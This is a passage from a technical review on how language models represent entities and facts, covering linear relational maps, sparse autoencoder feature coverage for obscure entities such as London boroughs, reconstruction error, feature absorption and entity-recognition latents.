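Let $F(\mathbf{s})$ be the late-layer vector that the model computes from the subject's vector $\mathbf{s}$ when the prompt names a relation. The model's computation is not linear, but any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough distance. Around a known subject $\mathbf{s}_i$,

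$$F(\mathbf{s}) \approx F(\mathbf{s}_i) + J_i\,(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{s}_i)$$

where $J_i$, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how much each entry of the output changes when each entry of $\mathbf{s}$ changes slightly. Averaging over several subjects gives one map for the whole relation:

$$W_r = \text{mean}(J_i) \qquad b_r = \text{mean}\big(F(\mathbf{s}_i) - J_i\mathbf{s}_i\big)$$

Merullo and colleagues averaged over eight subjects per relation and placed five worked examples in each prompt. Whether the model answered correctly about the eight subjects made little difference, so the team could use the same eight for every model and every stage of training, including early stages when the model still got most facts wrong.

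There are two ways to score a map. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map and the model predict the same first token. Causality measures whether running the map backwards can change the model's answer. Suppose that the model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", for which its output vector is $\mathbf{o}$, and that its output vector for the guitarist Cat Stevens is $\mathbf{o}'$. If the map is right, the change to Davis's vector that should turn the trumpet into a guitar is

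$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = W_r^{\dagger}\,(\mathbf{o}'-\mathbf{o})$$

where $W_r^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W_r$ that ignores its weakest directions, since these would mostly amplify noise. The researchers add $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ to Davis's vector and let the rest of the model run. In Hernandez and colleagues' version, the edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. Causality is the share of such edits that succeed.

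Merullo and colleagues prefer causality to faithfulness because a model may give the same answer for every subject early in training, and a map can easily score high on faithfulness by copying that answer. However, Hernandez and colleagues found that causality was higher than faithfulness in almost every relation, so a causality of 0.9 does not mean that the map reproduces 90% of the model's answers.

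### Co-occurrence and the linear map

Merullo and colleagues used 24 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother. For two OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens of training text for some 10,000 subjects and answers, and counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence. They could also count co-occurrences up to each of eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. For GPT-J, they had only document counts for the complete training text.

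The causality of a relation's map correlated at 0.82 with the relation's average co-occurrence count, 0.66 with the count of the subject alone and 0.59 with the count of the answer alone. Causality averaged above 0.9 for relations with more than about 1,000 co-occurrences per fact in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The smaller OLMo model needed more co-occurrences than the larger one, but three models are too few to establish a trend with size. Some relations below these thresholds also had good maps.

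The threshold stayed about the same throughout training. A count of 1,000 co-occurrences is one per 41 million tokens at the earliest checkpoint, but one per 2 billion tokens at the last. These maps therefore seem to depend on the total number of exposures rather than the rate, whereas the threshold for SAE latents is a rate. Training the same model on more text of the same kind should therefore give it good maps for more relations but leave the threshold for an SAE of a given size roughly unchanged.

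These results don't establish that co-occurrence causes a linear map to form. Training further models on altered data would test this directly, but Merullo and colleagues say they lacked the resources to do so.

### Where accuracy and the map disagree

Causality also correlated with accuracy (0.74) when the prompt included five examples, and by the end of training the two differed by 11 percentage points on average. In the final OLMo-7B model, Merullo and colleagues found only two relations with much higher accuracy than causality: which company makes a product and which constellation a star belongs to. The constellation relation had 84% accuracy but only 44% causality, and the stars and their constellations co-occur only about 21 times on average.

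Guessing from names, which also inflates accuracy on PopQA, may account for part of the surprisingly high accuracy of 84% on such rare facts. The data include stars such as "rho01 Cnc", where "Cnc" is the astronomers' abbreviation for Cancer. A model that has learned the abbreviations can give the right constellation even if its training data contained nothing about the star. A search for "rho01 Cnc" and "Cancer" together would also miss much of the text from which the model learned the abbreviation.

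The low causality may also come from the names. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, decoded what the newer OLMo-3-7B associates with each subject before the prompt names any relation. For "rho01 Cnc", the strongest associations were words like "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools. A linear map that starts from this subject's vector has little chance of producing the constellation Cancer, even if the model reaches that answer in another way.

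The opposite mismatch appeared in the relation that links a dish to its country. At one point in training, causality was 65% while accuracy was only 42%, though the gap later closed. Causality can exceed accuracy because it measures how often the model's predicted country for one dish can be changed to the country it predicts for another, and both predictions can be wrong. The model may have learned how to read a country from a dish's vector before the vectors contained the right countries. However, the relation has only 30 examples, so each percentage has a standard error of about nine or ten points, and Merullo and colleagues chose it as an illustration.

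Hernandez and colleagues had already found a more extreme case of a model answering correctly when no linear map could reproduce its answers. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods reproduced more than 6% of its predictions for this relation. They suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in one layer. They tested maps only on facts that the model got right, so their study could not have found linear maps for facts that it got wrong.

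### From relations to individual facts

An average over a relation can hide large differences between its facts. Suppose a relation covers 24 countries. One country co-occurs with its capital 20,000 times, and the other 23 do so 200 times each. The average is 1,025, just above the OLMo-7B threshold, although 23 of the 24 facts are far below it. The threshold therefore doesn't apply to a single entity, such as a musician who appears with her instrument 1,000 times.

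Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate individual frequencies from the maps. They trained a statistical model on OLMo-7B to predict how often an answer appears in the training text, then applied it to GPT-J. Its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% when they used only the language model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to the answers. The maps therefore contain information about frequency that recall alone does not. But the estimates for single facts are erratic. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times, and the predicted count was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. Predictions of the co-occurrence count were little better than guessing the average, even though co-occurrence is most closely related to causality across relations.

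Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link with frequency in OLMo-3-7B. Across 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence, 0.57 with answer frequency and only 0.14 with subject frequency. They scored the maps by faithfulness rather than causality, chose different relations and counted whole documents. Their result therefore isn't a failed replication, but it does suggest that the figure of 0.82 depends on the choice of score, relations and model.

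A better predictor was how highly the model's answer ranked among the words that a subject's vector already evokes in the neutral prompt "… is known for". This ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 across relations. Within each relation, it was much less predictive of which individual facts the map got right, with correlations from $-0.40$ to 0.66 and a median of 0.24.

Rohweder and colleagues attribute some of this to scoring only the first token. When asked where people had studied, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could score well just by predicting that word. Faithfulness for presidents' birth years was at first 1.0 because the model and the map both predicted a space, and it fell to 0.74 after a correction. The five-token criterion in the entity-cell study has a similar weakness, since "New" would count as a correct start for "New York".

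Models can also confuse an obscure person with a better-known namesake. For an actor called Rolf Thommessen, the strongest association was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its whistleblowing services. In such cases, both a wrong answer and any feature that a search finds may be about the namesake.

*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) compares common and rare facts by their circuits, the sets of model components that are enough to recall them. It reports that circuits found from common facts did relatively poorly on rare ones, while circuits found from rare facts did about as well on common facts as the circuits found from common facts did. This suggests that the model retrieves both kinds in much the same way, and that rare facts are harder to recall because it has stored them less well. The paper compares groups of facts,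 so it doesn't show whether any one entity has its own representation.

Rohweder and colleagues made the most direct entity-level comparison in a small test of 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo-3-7B named both cities correctly for every country, but the linear maps for capitals and for largest cities each recovered only 12. Each map was right for seven of the nine countries in the original data and five of the 13 that the team added, which the team describes as rarer in text. The mistakes included Paris for both Morocco and Ivory Coast.

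With so few countries, a gap of this size in favour of the original nine would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The gap still suggests that the map gets worse for rarer countries before the answers do, because the relation is the same for every country and the model's accuracy is 100% in both groups. The test excluded every country for which the model got either city wrong, so it could not find a country for which the map works but the model's own answer is wrong.

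## Correct answers about entities with no feature found

Claude 3 Sonnet listed every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues could find features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They suggest that features for the rest might appear in larger dictionaries, but other explanations also fit the result.

### What the boroughs establish

The list is weak evidence about any one borough. Many web pages print the boroughs in alphabetical order, so a model could write "Bexley" after "Barnet" without having learned where Bexley is. The model also has to produce each name to list the boroughs, whereas the feature search looked for latents that are active when the model reads the name. Sonnet's ability to name streets in many of the boroughs is better evidence, but Templeton and colleagues don't report whether those boroughs include the ones for which they found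 no feature.

London has 32 boroughs, so about 13 had no feature. To find out what Sonnet knows about those 13, researchers would have to ask varied questions about each, such as which boroughs it borders and where its town hall is. They would also have to leave out questions whose answers are in the borough's name, such as which river Richmond upon Thames is on.

Suppose Sonnet passes such a test for Bexley, and Bexley is one of the 13. The possible explanations for the missing feature overlap. A small dictionary would explain why Bexley has no latent of its own, but the information would still have to be either spread across other latents or in the reconstruction error.

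### A larger or more specialized dictionary

If the dictionary is the problem, an SAE with more latents or more training text about London should find the missing boroughs. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested the effect of the training text while keeping the number of latents fixed. They started with an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on the activations of Google's Gemma 2B on general web text. They trained one version further on the general text and another on 13.9 million tokens of passages from that text, retrieved for their similarity to 9,200 tokens from physics papers.

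They then checked which tokens in a separate set of physics papers were among the ten that some latent most strongly promotes in the model's output. The specialized SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. A repeat with toxic text gave similar results. Gemma did not change, so its activations must already have contained some representation of the extra terms.

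This is good evidence that a general SAE misses concepts that the model represents. It is less direct evidence about entities, because a latent that promotes a word in the output may be a "say X" feature rather than a feature for X. Many names also span several tokens, which the test counts separately.

The gain from specializing could be large. Suppose that text about London makes up a thousandth of a corpus and contains every mention of Bexley. Bexley would then appear a thousand times as often in the training data of an SAE trained only on that text. If the threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured also applied here, this would improve the chance of finding a latent for Bexley as much as giving the SAE a thousand times as many alive latents would.

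Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective. Instead of minimizing the average loss over a batch of $n$ examples, they minimized

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{e^{tL_1}+e^{tL_2}+\dots+e^{tL_n}}{n}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the SAE's loss on example $i$ and $t$ is a positive number. The larger $t$ is, the more the examples with the highest loss count. If 99 examples have a loss of 1, one has a loss of 5 and $t=2$, the single bad example gets 97% of the weight in the next update, compared with 1% in ordinary training. This should help with obscure entities if the SAE reconstructs them badly. Muhamed and colleagues report that it covers more rare concepts but gives less precise control over each.

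A result from the small model GPT-2 shows even more clearly that a model can represent something for which the SAE has no latent. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines latents that each respond to a single token. In layer 0, 66.5% of these latents correspond to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, and only 27.8% to rarer ones. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a token in that range has, on average, about eleven times as many such latents as a rarer one. But GPT-2 has a separate input vector for every token, so it starts with a distinct representation of each rare token, even though few of them have their own latent.

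The test for the boroughs would be to train SAEs of several sizes on text about London and see whether latents appear for the 13 boroughs that lacked them. However, an SAE might also form such latents by merging general features.

### Combinations of general features

A model could identify an entity without a dedicated feature by combining features for its attributes. In Templeton and colleagues' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. With 100 attribute features and five active at a time, there are more than 75 million possible combinations.

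However, some combinations of general features are too coarse to identify an entity. "London borough" and "south-east London" would narrow Bexley down to a handful of candidates but would not separate it from Bromley. A model that relied on those two features alone could correctly identify which side of the Thames Bexley is on, but would probably give a neighbouring borough's town hall as Bexley's. Such mistakes would suggest that the combination is too coarse, while correct answers to detailed questions would mean that the model has something more specific.

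A more direct test is to replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and ask the question again. If the answer is still correct, the latents together contain enough information to produce it. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran this test on 40 cities with single-token names. They chose cities whose country and continent the model gave correctly when the prompt included five examples. With an SAE from OpenAI, 95% of the answers remained correct after reconstruction at layer 1, and about 90% at layer 5.

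The study did not check which cities had their own latents, so those latents may have carried some of the information. To test whether a combination of latents carries it instead, researchers could switch off every latent that responds to only one city and then repeat the questions.

If the answers are lost, the reason is harder to determine. Reconstructions from another SAE left at most 1% of the answers correct at layer 1, yet swapping that SAE's latents between cities made the model give the intended country 86% of the time. The latents therefore probably contained information that the plain reconstruction did not deliver in a usable form. A bad reconstruction can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact.

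In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence that a concept can be easier to recover from several latents than from one. For 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing a profession from a biography, they trained a classifier on the one, two or five most relevant latents. They compared it with a classifier trained on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The advantage of the SAE latents grew substantially as the number used increased from one to five. However, a profession is a much broader concept than a borough.

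### Information in the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the difference between the activation $\mathbf{x}$ and the SAE's output $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Suppose that the model represents Bexley with a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1, and that the dictionary has nothing close to it. If the other active features are perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}$, the strength of the Bexley feature is $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, and the error includes

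$$(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}$$

This is a linear function of $\mathbf{x}$. Features missing from the dictionary should therefore make the error partly predictable from the activation.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how predictable the error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from activation to error on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

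In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error stayed about the same size as the number of latents grew, as long as the number active on each token stayed roughly constant. The linear part shrank. Engels and colleagues infer that the features larger dictionaries pick up come from the linear part. They also trained new SAEs on each part separately. Those trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable latents than those trained on the linear part. Nonlinear error still contributes, in proportion to its size, to the damage that reconstructions do to the model's predictions.

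A larger dictionary may eventually isolate the information about Bexley if it is in the linear part, but adding latents of the same kind may not help if it is in the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues did not test facts about entities, and their regression could hardly have detected an obscure one. A name that occurs once in 12 million tokens would most likely be absent from their 150,000 training tokens, so it would not affect the fitted map.

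Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. An entity that a small SAE reconstructs badly may therefore still be among the worst reconstructed in a larger one, even if its error falls.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) suggests, from a mathematical analysis of optimal dictionaries, that a feature can stay in the error at the end of training if it varies widely while the dictionary's existing latents are off. The paper also applies an SAE trained on web text to computer code. The error contained whitespace patterns that the SAE could usefully have captured, which again shows how much an SAE's features depend on its training text.

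One test in SAEBench offers a little evidence about entities. Karvonen and colleagues copy some latent values from Tokyo to Paris, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. Also adding back the original reconstruction error for Paris often lowered the score by about 0.02, possibly because the error contained some information about France, which pulled the answer back towards France. The effect is small, and the test used the 500 entities that the model answered about best, so the result may not apply to obscure ones.

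Researchers could run a similar exchange on the boroughs by giving the model the average reconstruction for all boroughs plus the error vector for Bexley. If the model answered correctly about Bexley, the error vector would contain enough information to identify the borough. They should also try the error vector for Bromley, which ought to produce answers about Bromley instead.

### Absorption by another latent

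Absorption happens when one concept implies another. Everything in Bexley is in London, so an SAE with a latent for each would activate both whenever the text mentions Bexley. The SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by including the London information in the Bexley latent and leaving the London latent off for those mentions. The London latent then has an arbitrary gap and effectively means "London, except Bexley".

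Absorption in this sense normally makes the general feature harder to find, not the specific one. A search for a Bexley feature would succeed, but a search for an "in London" feature might fail on Bexley. Absorption therefore cannot explain why 13 boroughs have no latent. The reverse, in which a general latent replaces the specific ones, would explain it.

*HiPACE* (2026) calculates when that reverse process lowers an SAE's loss. Suppose that $k$ members of a family are active at once, that each has a part of its own with length $\alpha$ perpendicular to the others, and that every active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents for all the members cost $k\lambda$. A single latent for the family costs $\lambda$ but loses the individual parts, which adds $k\alpha^2$ to the error. The single latent is cheaper if

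$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

which is the threshold that *HiPACE* gives. When only one borough is active, $k=1$ and the family latent is never cheaper, because the separate latent uses just as few activations and loses nothing. The pressure to merge therefore comes from text that evokes several boroughs together. The formula also leaves out the limited size of the dictionary, which is a more obvious reason for a rare borough to go without a latent.

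Researchers usually measure absorption with first letters, because they know exactly which words begin with S. In the SAEBench version, they train a classifier (a probe) to find the direction that represents a letter, and then identify the main latents for it. On words that the probe classifies correctly but the main latents do not fully account for, the absorption score is

$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

where $M$ is how much of the letter direction the main latents supply and $A$ is how much comes from others. If the "starts with S" latent supplies 1 unit on the word "short" and a latent for "short" supplies 3, the score is 0.75.

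Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, checked whether absorption is higher for rare letters than for common ones in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. It does not appear to be. Across the 26 letters, frequency and absorption had a correlation of 0.30, which could easily be chance, and a rank correlation of 0.40, which is just significant at the 5% level. Both are positive, so absorption may be slightly higher for common letters. The rare letters Q, J and X all had rates below 0.1. This is only weak evidence about entities, because even Q is a general feature shared by many words, while an entity is usually the specific concept in the pair.

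Absorption varies widely between models. With the same SAE design, Jin and colleagues measured an average of 0.19 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.15 in Llama 3 8B and less than 0.01 in Qwen3-8B, though they used a different layer for Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, except in the nested Matryoshka design, where it barely changes. A larger dictionary could therefore add the missing latent for Bexley but cause the latent for London to stop firing in some places where it should.

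A latent can also be missing without absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that in some very sparse SAEs, the best latents for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of the words starting with that letter, and no other latent absorbed the rest. A probe still classified words by their first letter, so the model's activations contained information that the SAE had no latent for.

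The same measurement would work for Bexley, with a probe trained to separate text about Bexley from text about other boroughs. If a latent for south-east London or for Bromley accounted for most of the probe's direction, the SAE would have merged Bexley with that area, much as some entities share a neuron. If no latent accounted for it, the information would be in the reconstruction error.

### Codes spread over many neurons

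A model can store an entity's attributes in directions that involve hundreds of neurons. Searching one neuron at a time would miss these directions, and so would an SAE unless its latents happened to align with them. A supervised method can look for them directly because it uses the correct answers during training.

Chaudhary and Geiger compared the two approaches by trying to change a city's country in GPT-2 without changing its continent. To move Toronto to Japan, for example, they replaced selected parts of its vector with the corresponding parts of Tokyo's. Ideally, GPT-2 would then place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. For the neurons and each SAE, they trained a mask to select which units to replace. The supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS), also rotated the vector so it could replace directions that span multiple neurons.

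| Parts replaced at layer 1 | Country changes as intended | Continent stays correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| Apollo SAE, trained to match the output and later layers | 86% | 33% | 59% |
| Apollo SAE, trained to match the output | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% |

The average of about 70% for neurons and the OpenAI SAE may reflect almost no separation between country and continent. Replacing the whole vector would nearly always change the country, and the continent would stay correct whenever the two cities shared one. If about half of the pairs did, the average would be close to 75%. The neuron mask replaced 89% of the neurons, which is close to the whole vector. The training objective did not penalize large masks, so this doesn't show that so many neurons are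 needed.

DAS did much better, so directions that separate country from continent exist. But Chaudhary and Geiger drew their training and test pairs from the same 40 cities, and GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 dimensions. With that many dimensions, a supervised method can find directions that fit those 40 cities even if the model doesn't use those directions for cities in general. A stricter test would use cities that weren't in the training data for DAS.

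The layer searched also matters. DAS averaged about 95% in the first seven layers, then declined as the model moved information from the city's name to other tokens. Templeton and colleagues looked for the boroughs only at the last token of the name in the middle layer. By that layer, Sonnet might have already moved some of its information about a borough to other tokens, or might not yet have assembled it.

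SAEBench repeated this kind of test on a larger scale with Gemma 2 2B, covering the country, continent and language of cities and the birthplace, field and gender of Nobel laureates. A supervised method like DAS scored 0.87 out of 1, which Karvonen and colleagues use as a ceiling for the SAEs. Among SAEs of typical sparsity (20 to 200 active latents per token), the Matryoshka design did best. Scores were higher still with more than 400 active latents per token. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse SAE has to represent several concepts with each latent, which makes it harder to change one attribute alone.

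Both experiments test for attributes rather than entity-specific features. They show that an SAE can fail to isolate information about entities even when the model answers questions about them correctly, but they don't measure how often an entity lacks its own latent.

### Whether a missing feature is evidence of missing knowledge

A perfectly trained SAE could still miss features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues mathematically that minimizing an SAE's loss does not generally recover a model's true features unless very few are active at once. Failing to find a feature for an entity can still be some evidence that the model knows little about it, if the same search usually finds features for entities the model knows.

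Let $f_k$ be the share of known entities for which a search finds a feature, and $f_u$ the share of unknown ones. Finding no feature multiplies the odds that the entity is unknown by

$$\frac{1-f_u}{1-f_k}$$

The table assumes that unknown entities never have features ($f_u=0$) and that, before the search, the entity is equally likely to be known or unknown.

| Known entities with a feature | Odds multiplied by | Chance that an entity without a feature is unknown |
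|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 51% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 95% | 20 | 95% |

The middle row fits the London boroughs if listing them counts as knowledge. In that row, a missing feature is modest evidence of ignorance, and that conclusion would be wrong for all 13 boroughs. The first row is more realistic for a very obscure entity, so a missing feature there reveals almost nothing. A missing feature would be strong evidence of ignorance only for famous entities, and models usually answer questions about those correctly anyway.

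The shares should come from entities of similar frequency, so that popularity alone does not make a missing feature seem informative. The odds also change less if the search finds features for some entities that the model cannot answer questions about.

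## Features found for entities the model cannot answer about

Suppose a search finds a feature for Carol Jantsch, but the model says she plays the violin. The mistake could have come from any of several steps between reading her name and writing the answer.

### From a name to an answer

Ferrando and colleagues traced these steps in two Gemma 2 models. They ran a model on a prompt about an unknown entity, copied in parts of its computation from a prompt about a known one, and measured how far the right answer recovered. The results fit a sequence that earlier researchers had found in other models:

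1. Early attention heads merge the tokens of the name into the vector at its last token.
2. MLPs at that position add information that the model has stored about the entity.
3. Later attention heads extract the attribute that the prompt asks for and carry it to the end of the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer or declines to give one.

A feature search can succeed once step 1 has worked, but a correct answer needs all four steps. An SAE benefits from a dedicated latent each time a name appears, whether or not the model has stored any facts about its bearer. A researcher whose name appears in thousands of reference lists could get a latent even if the text contains almost no information about her.

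### Latents that separate known from unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues found their entity-recognition latents using basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They had Gemma complete sentences about each entity's attributes, then labelled the entity known if Gemma got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none right. They scored each latent by how much more often it fired on one group than on the other. A latent that fires on 95% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.90.

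To find latents that work for every type of entity, researchers compared each latent's lowest score across the four types and chose the latent with the highest. They excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off.

A check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-entity latents fired more often on these titles and the known-entity latents fired less often. Some titles may still have appeared in the training text for other reasons.

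To test whether the latents affect behaviour, the researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream. On 100 questions about unknown entities, the unsteered model refused some of the time. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four entity types. The added vector was about twice as long as the stream's own vector, so this result shows the direction's effect at an extreme setting. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the weights so that no layer could write along the direction, which is better evidence that the model normally uses it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

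The same direction also interferes with step 3. Two of the heads that extract attributes attend more to the name when the entity is known, and steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced that attention even for known entities. If this latent fired on Jantsch's name by mistake, the model might fail to retrieve facts it had stored about her.

These latents don't count towards entity-specific coverage, because each one fires on many entities. Ferrando and colleagues also used the model's answers to select them, so counting a latent as a feature for every entity it fires on would make coverage follow accuracy almost automatically.

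A single model could also have an active feature for a specific person while a recognition latent marks the person's name as unfamiliar. The unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan", and Yona and colleagues found the same entity cell for most misspellings of Barack Obama, but these results come from different models.

The rule for labelling entities discards any entity with exactly one correct attribute, which removes many of the cases that matter most here. Suppose each entity has three tested attributes and the model gets each one right independently. If its chance on each attribute is 30%, the rule discards the entity 44% of the time. At 90% it discards only 3%, and at 2% about 6%. The missing entities are therefore mostly ones the model has patchy knowledge of, and these are likely candidates for having a feature even though the model can't answer reliably about them. Removing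 them makes recognition and recall look more closely linked than they are.

Partial knowledge may also make models less cautious. *HalluLens* (2025) tested models with questions about invented businesses and events in real places. Models refused less often and made up answers more often when the place was moderately common than when it was rare or very common.

### A familiar name and a wrong paper title

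In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a network of 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLPs, then traced how those features influenced one another on particular prompts.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replies that it can't find a sports figure of that name. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this reply. They appear to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and "unknown name" features strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates features related to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so Claude answers "Basketball".

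Boosting the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Claude name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". However, activating the unknown-name features did not make Claude refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be very strong to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism. They also say their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

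They then asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and inhibiting them strongly enough led Claude to refuse. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who contributed to the study, Claude said it couldn't name a paper with confidence, and none of the known-answer features were active.

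Claude probably recognized Karpathy because it had learned other things about him, and this seems to have been enough to suppress the refusal even though it could not recall a paper. Recognition appears to apply to the whole entity rather than to the specific fact requested.

But Karpathy is not a clear example of an entity that has a feature but that the model cannot answer questions about. The paper Claude wrongly attributed to him is at least in his field, so Claude had learned something about him and might have answered a question about his profession correctly. Claude may also have learned the title of a paper he did write, despite giving a wrong one here. Lindsey and colleagues do not report whether Claude has a feature specific to Karpathy.

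*Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that when models answer incorrectly, they tend to name entities that are more popular than the correct answer or more strongly associated with the subject. Some of this pattern would appear even if models had no preference for popular entities, because they make more mistakes when the correct answer is obscure, and almost any wrong answer will then be more popular than the right one.

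*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives evidence against a simple preference for famous names. Each of its questions about scientists offers one correct and one incorrect candidate. One GPT setting chose the incorrect scientist 13.5% of the time when that scientist was the less famous of the two, and 8.2% of the time when that scientist was the more famous. All the other settings showed the same pattern. A model has probably learned enough about a famous scientist to rule them out. The paper attributes the mistakes to associations between a person and a particular field, award or institution. The link between Karpathy and deep learning would be one such association.

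### Recognition can come before recall

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of recognition without recall. The study covers four Polish language models and four types of entity: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each type has 42 famous entities, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka measures how strongly the activity in an MLP layer is concentrated in a few neurons before the model writes anything.

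The better of two familiarity measures separated famous from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every model. AUROC is the probability that the measure ranks a random famous entity as more familiar than a random invented one, so guessing would score 0.5. The measure separated famous from obscure real entities just as well (0.96 to 1.00), so the result does not depend on odd spellings in the invented names.

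Answers improved much more with model size. Brzezinka asked who each athlete was and sampled five replies. A language model then graded the replies under a strict rule, which required all five to be fully correct, and a looser one, which focused on key facts.

| Model size (parameters) | Famous athletes correct, strict rule | Famous athletes correct, looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
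| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model therefore responds differently to famous names even though it describes few of the people correctly. The strict column overstates the failure, because small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented title, and some replies failed only because they hit a length limit. Even under the looser rule, the smallest model failed on 36 of the 42. Among famous athletes, the concentration measures predicted correct answers no better than the model's uncertainty about its first word did.

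The signal could reflect little more than how often a name appeared in the training data. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can predict from a model's activations whether an entity appeared in its training data at all, and that the layers just before the middle work best. Appearing in the training data is a much weaker condition than the model having learned facts about the entity.

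Asking models whether they recognize a name cannot reliably replace examining their internals. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three recent models claimed to recognize nearly every public figure they were asked about, even among the third with the fewest page views. They also recalled the figures' gender and age correctly more than 97% of the time. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna also claimed to recognize 14% to 20% of invented names as specific people.

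### Stored facts that models fail to produce

A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact (step 2) or that it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it (step 3). In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the original text leading up to it, typically about 100 words. They count it as known if the model can also answer four questions about it without that text, with more than half of the gradable replies to each question correct. Two of the questions are about the object of the fact, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two are about the reverse, such as which band played its first gig at that club.

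The study compared facts from the least viewed and most viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. "Thinking" means the model generates intermediate text before answering. The results for Gemini-3-Pro follow.

| | Least viewed fifth | Most viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | about 83% | about 96% |

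Multiplying the first two rows shows that Gemini-3-Pro could recall about 60% of the less popular facts and 84% of the more popular ones without thinking. If it had stored both groups equally well, this 24-point gap would shrink by only three or four points. Its accuracy therefore rises with popularity mostly because of differences in recall rather than storage, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

This may overstate how much the model has stored, since 100 words of context can help it infer an answer. Calderon and colleagues had a language model filter out facts that seemed guessable, but a stronger model may be able to guess some of those that remain. Even the least viewed pages in the sample are Wikipedia articles, so the results may not extend to entities too obscure to have an article.

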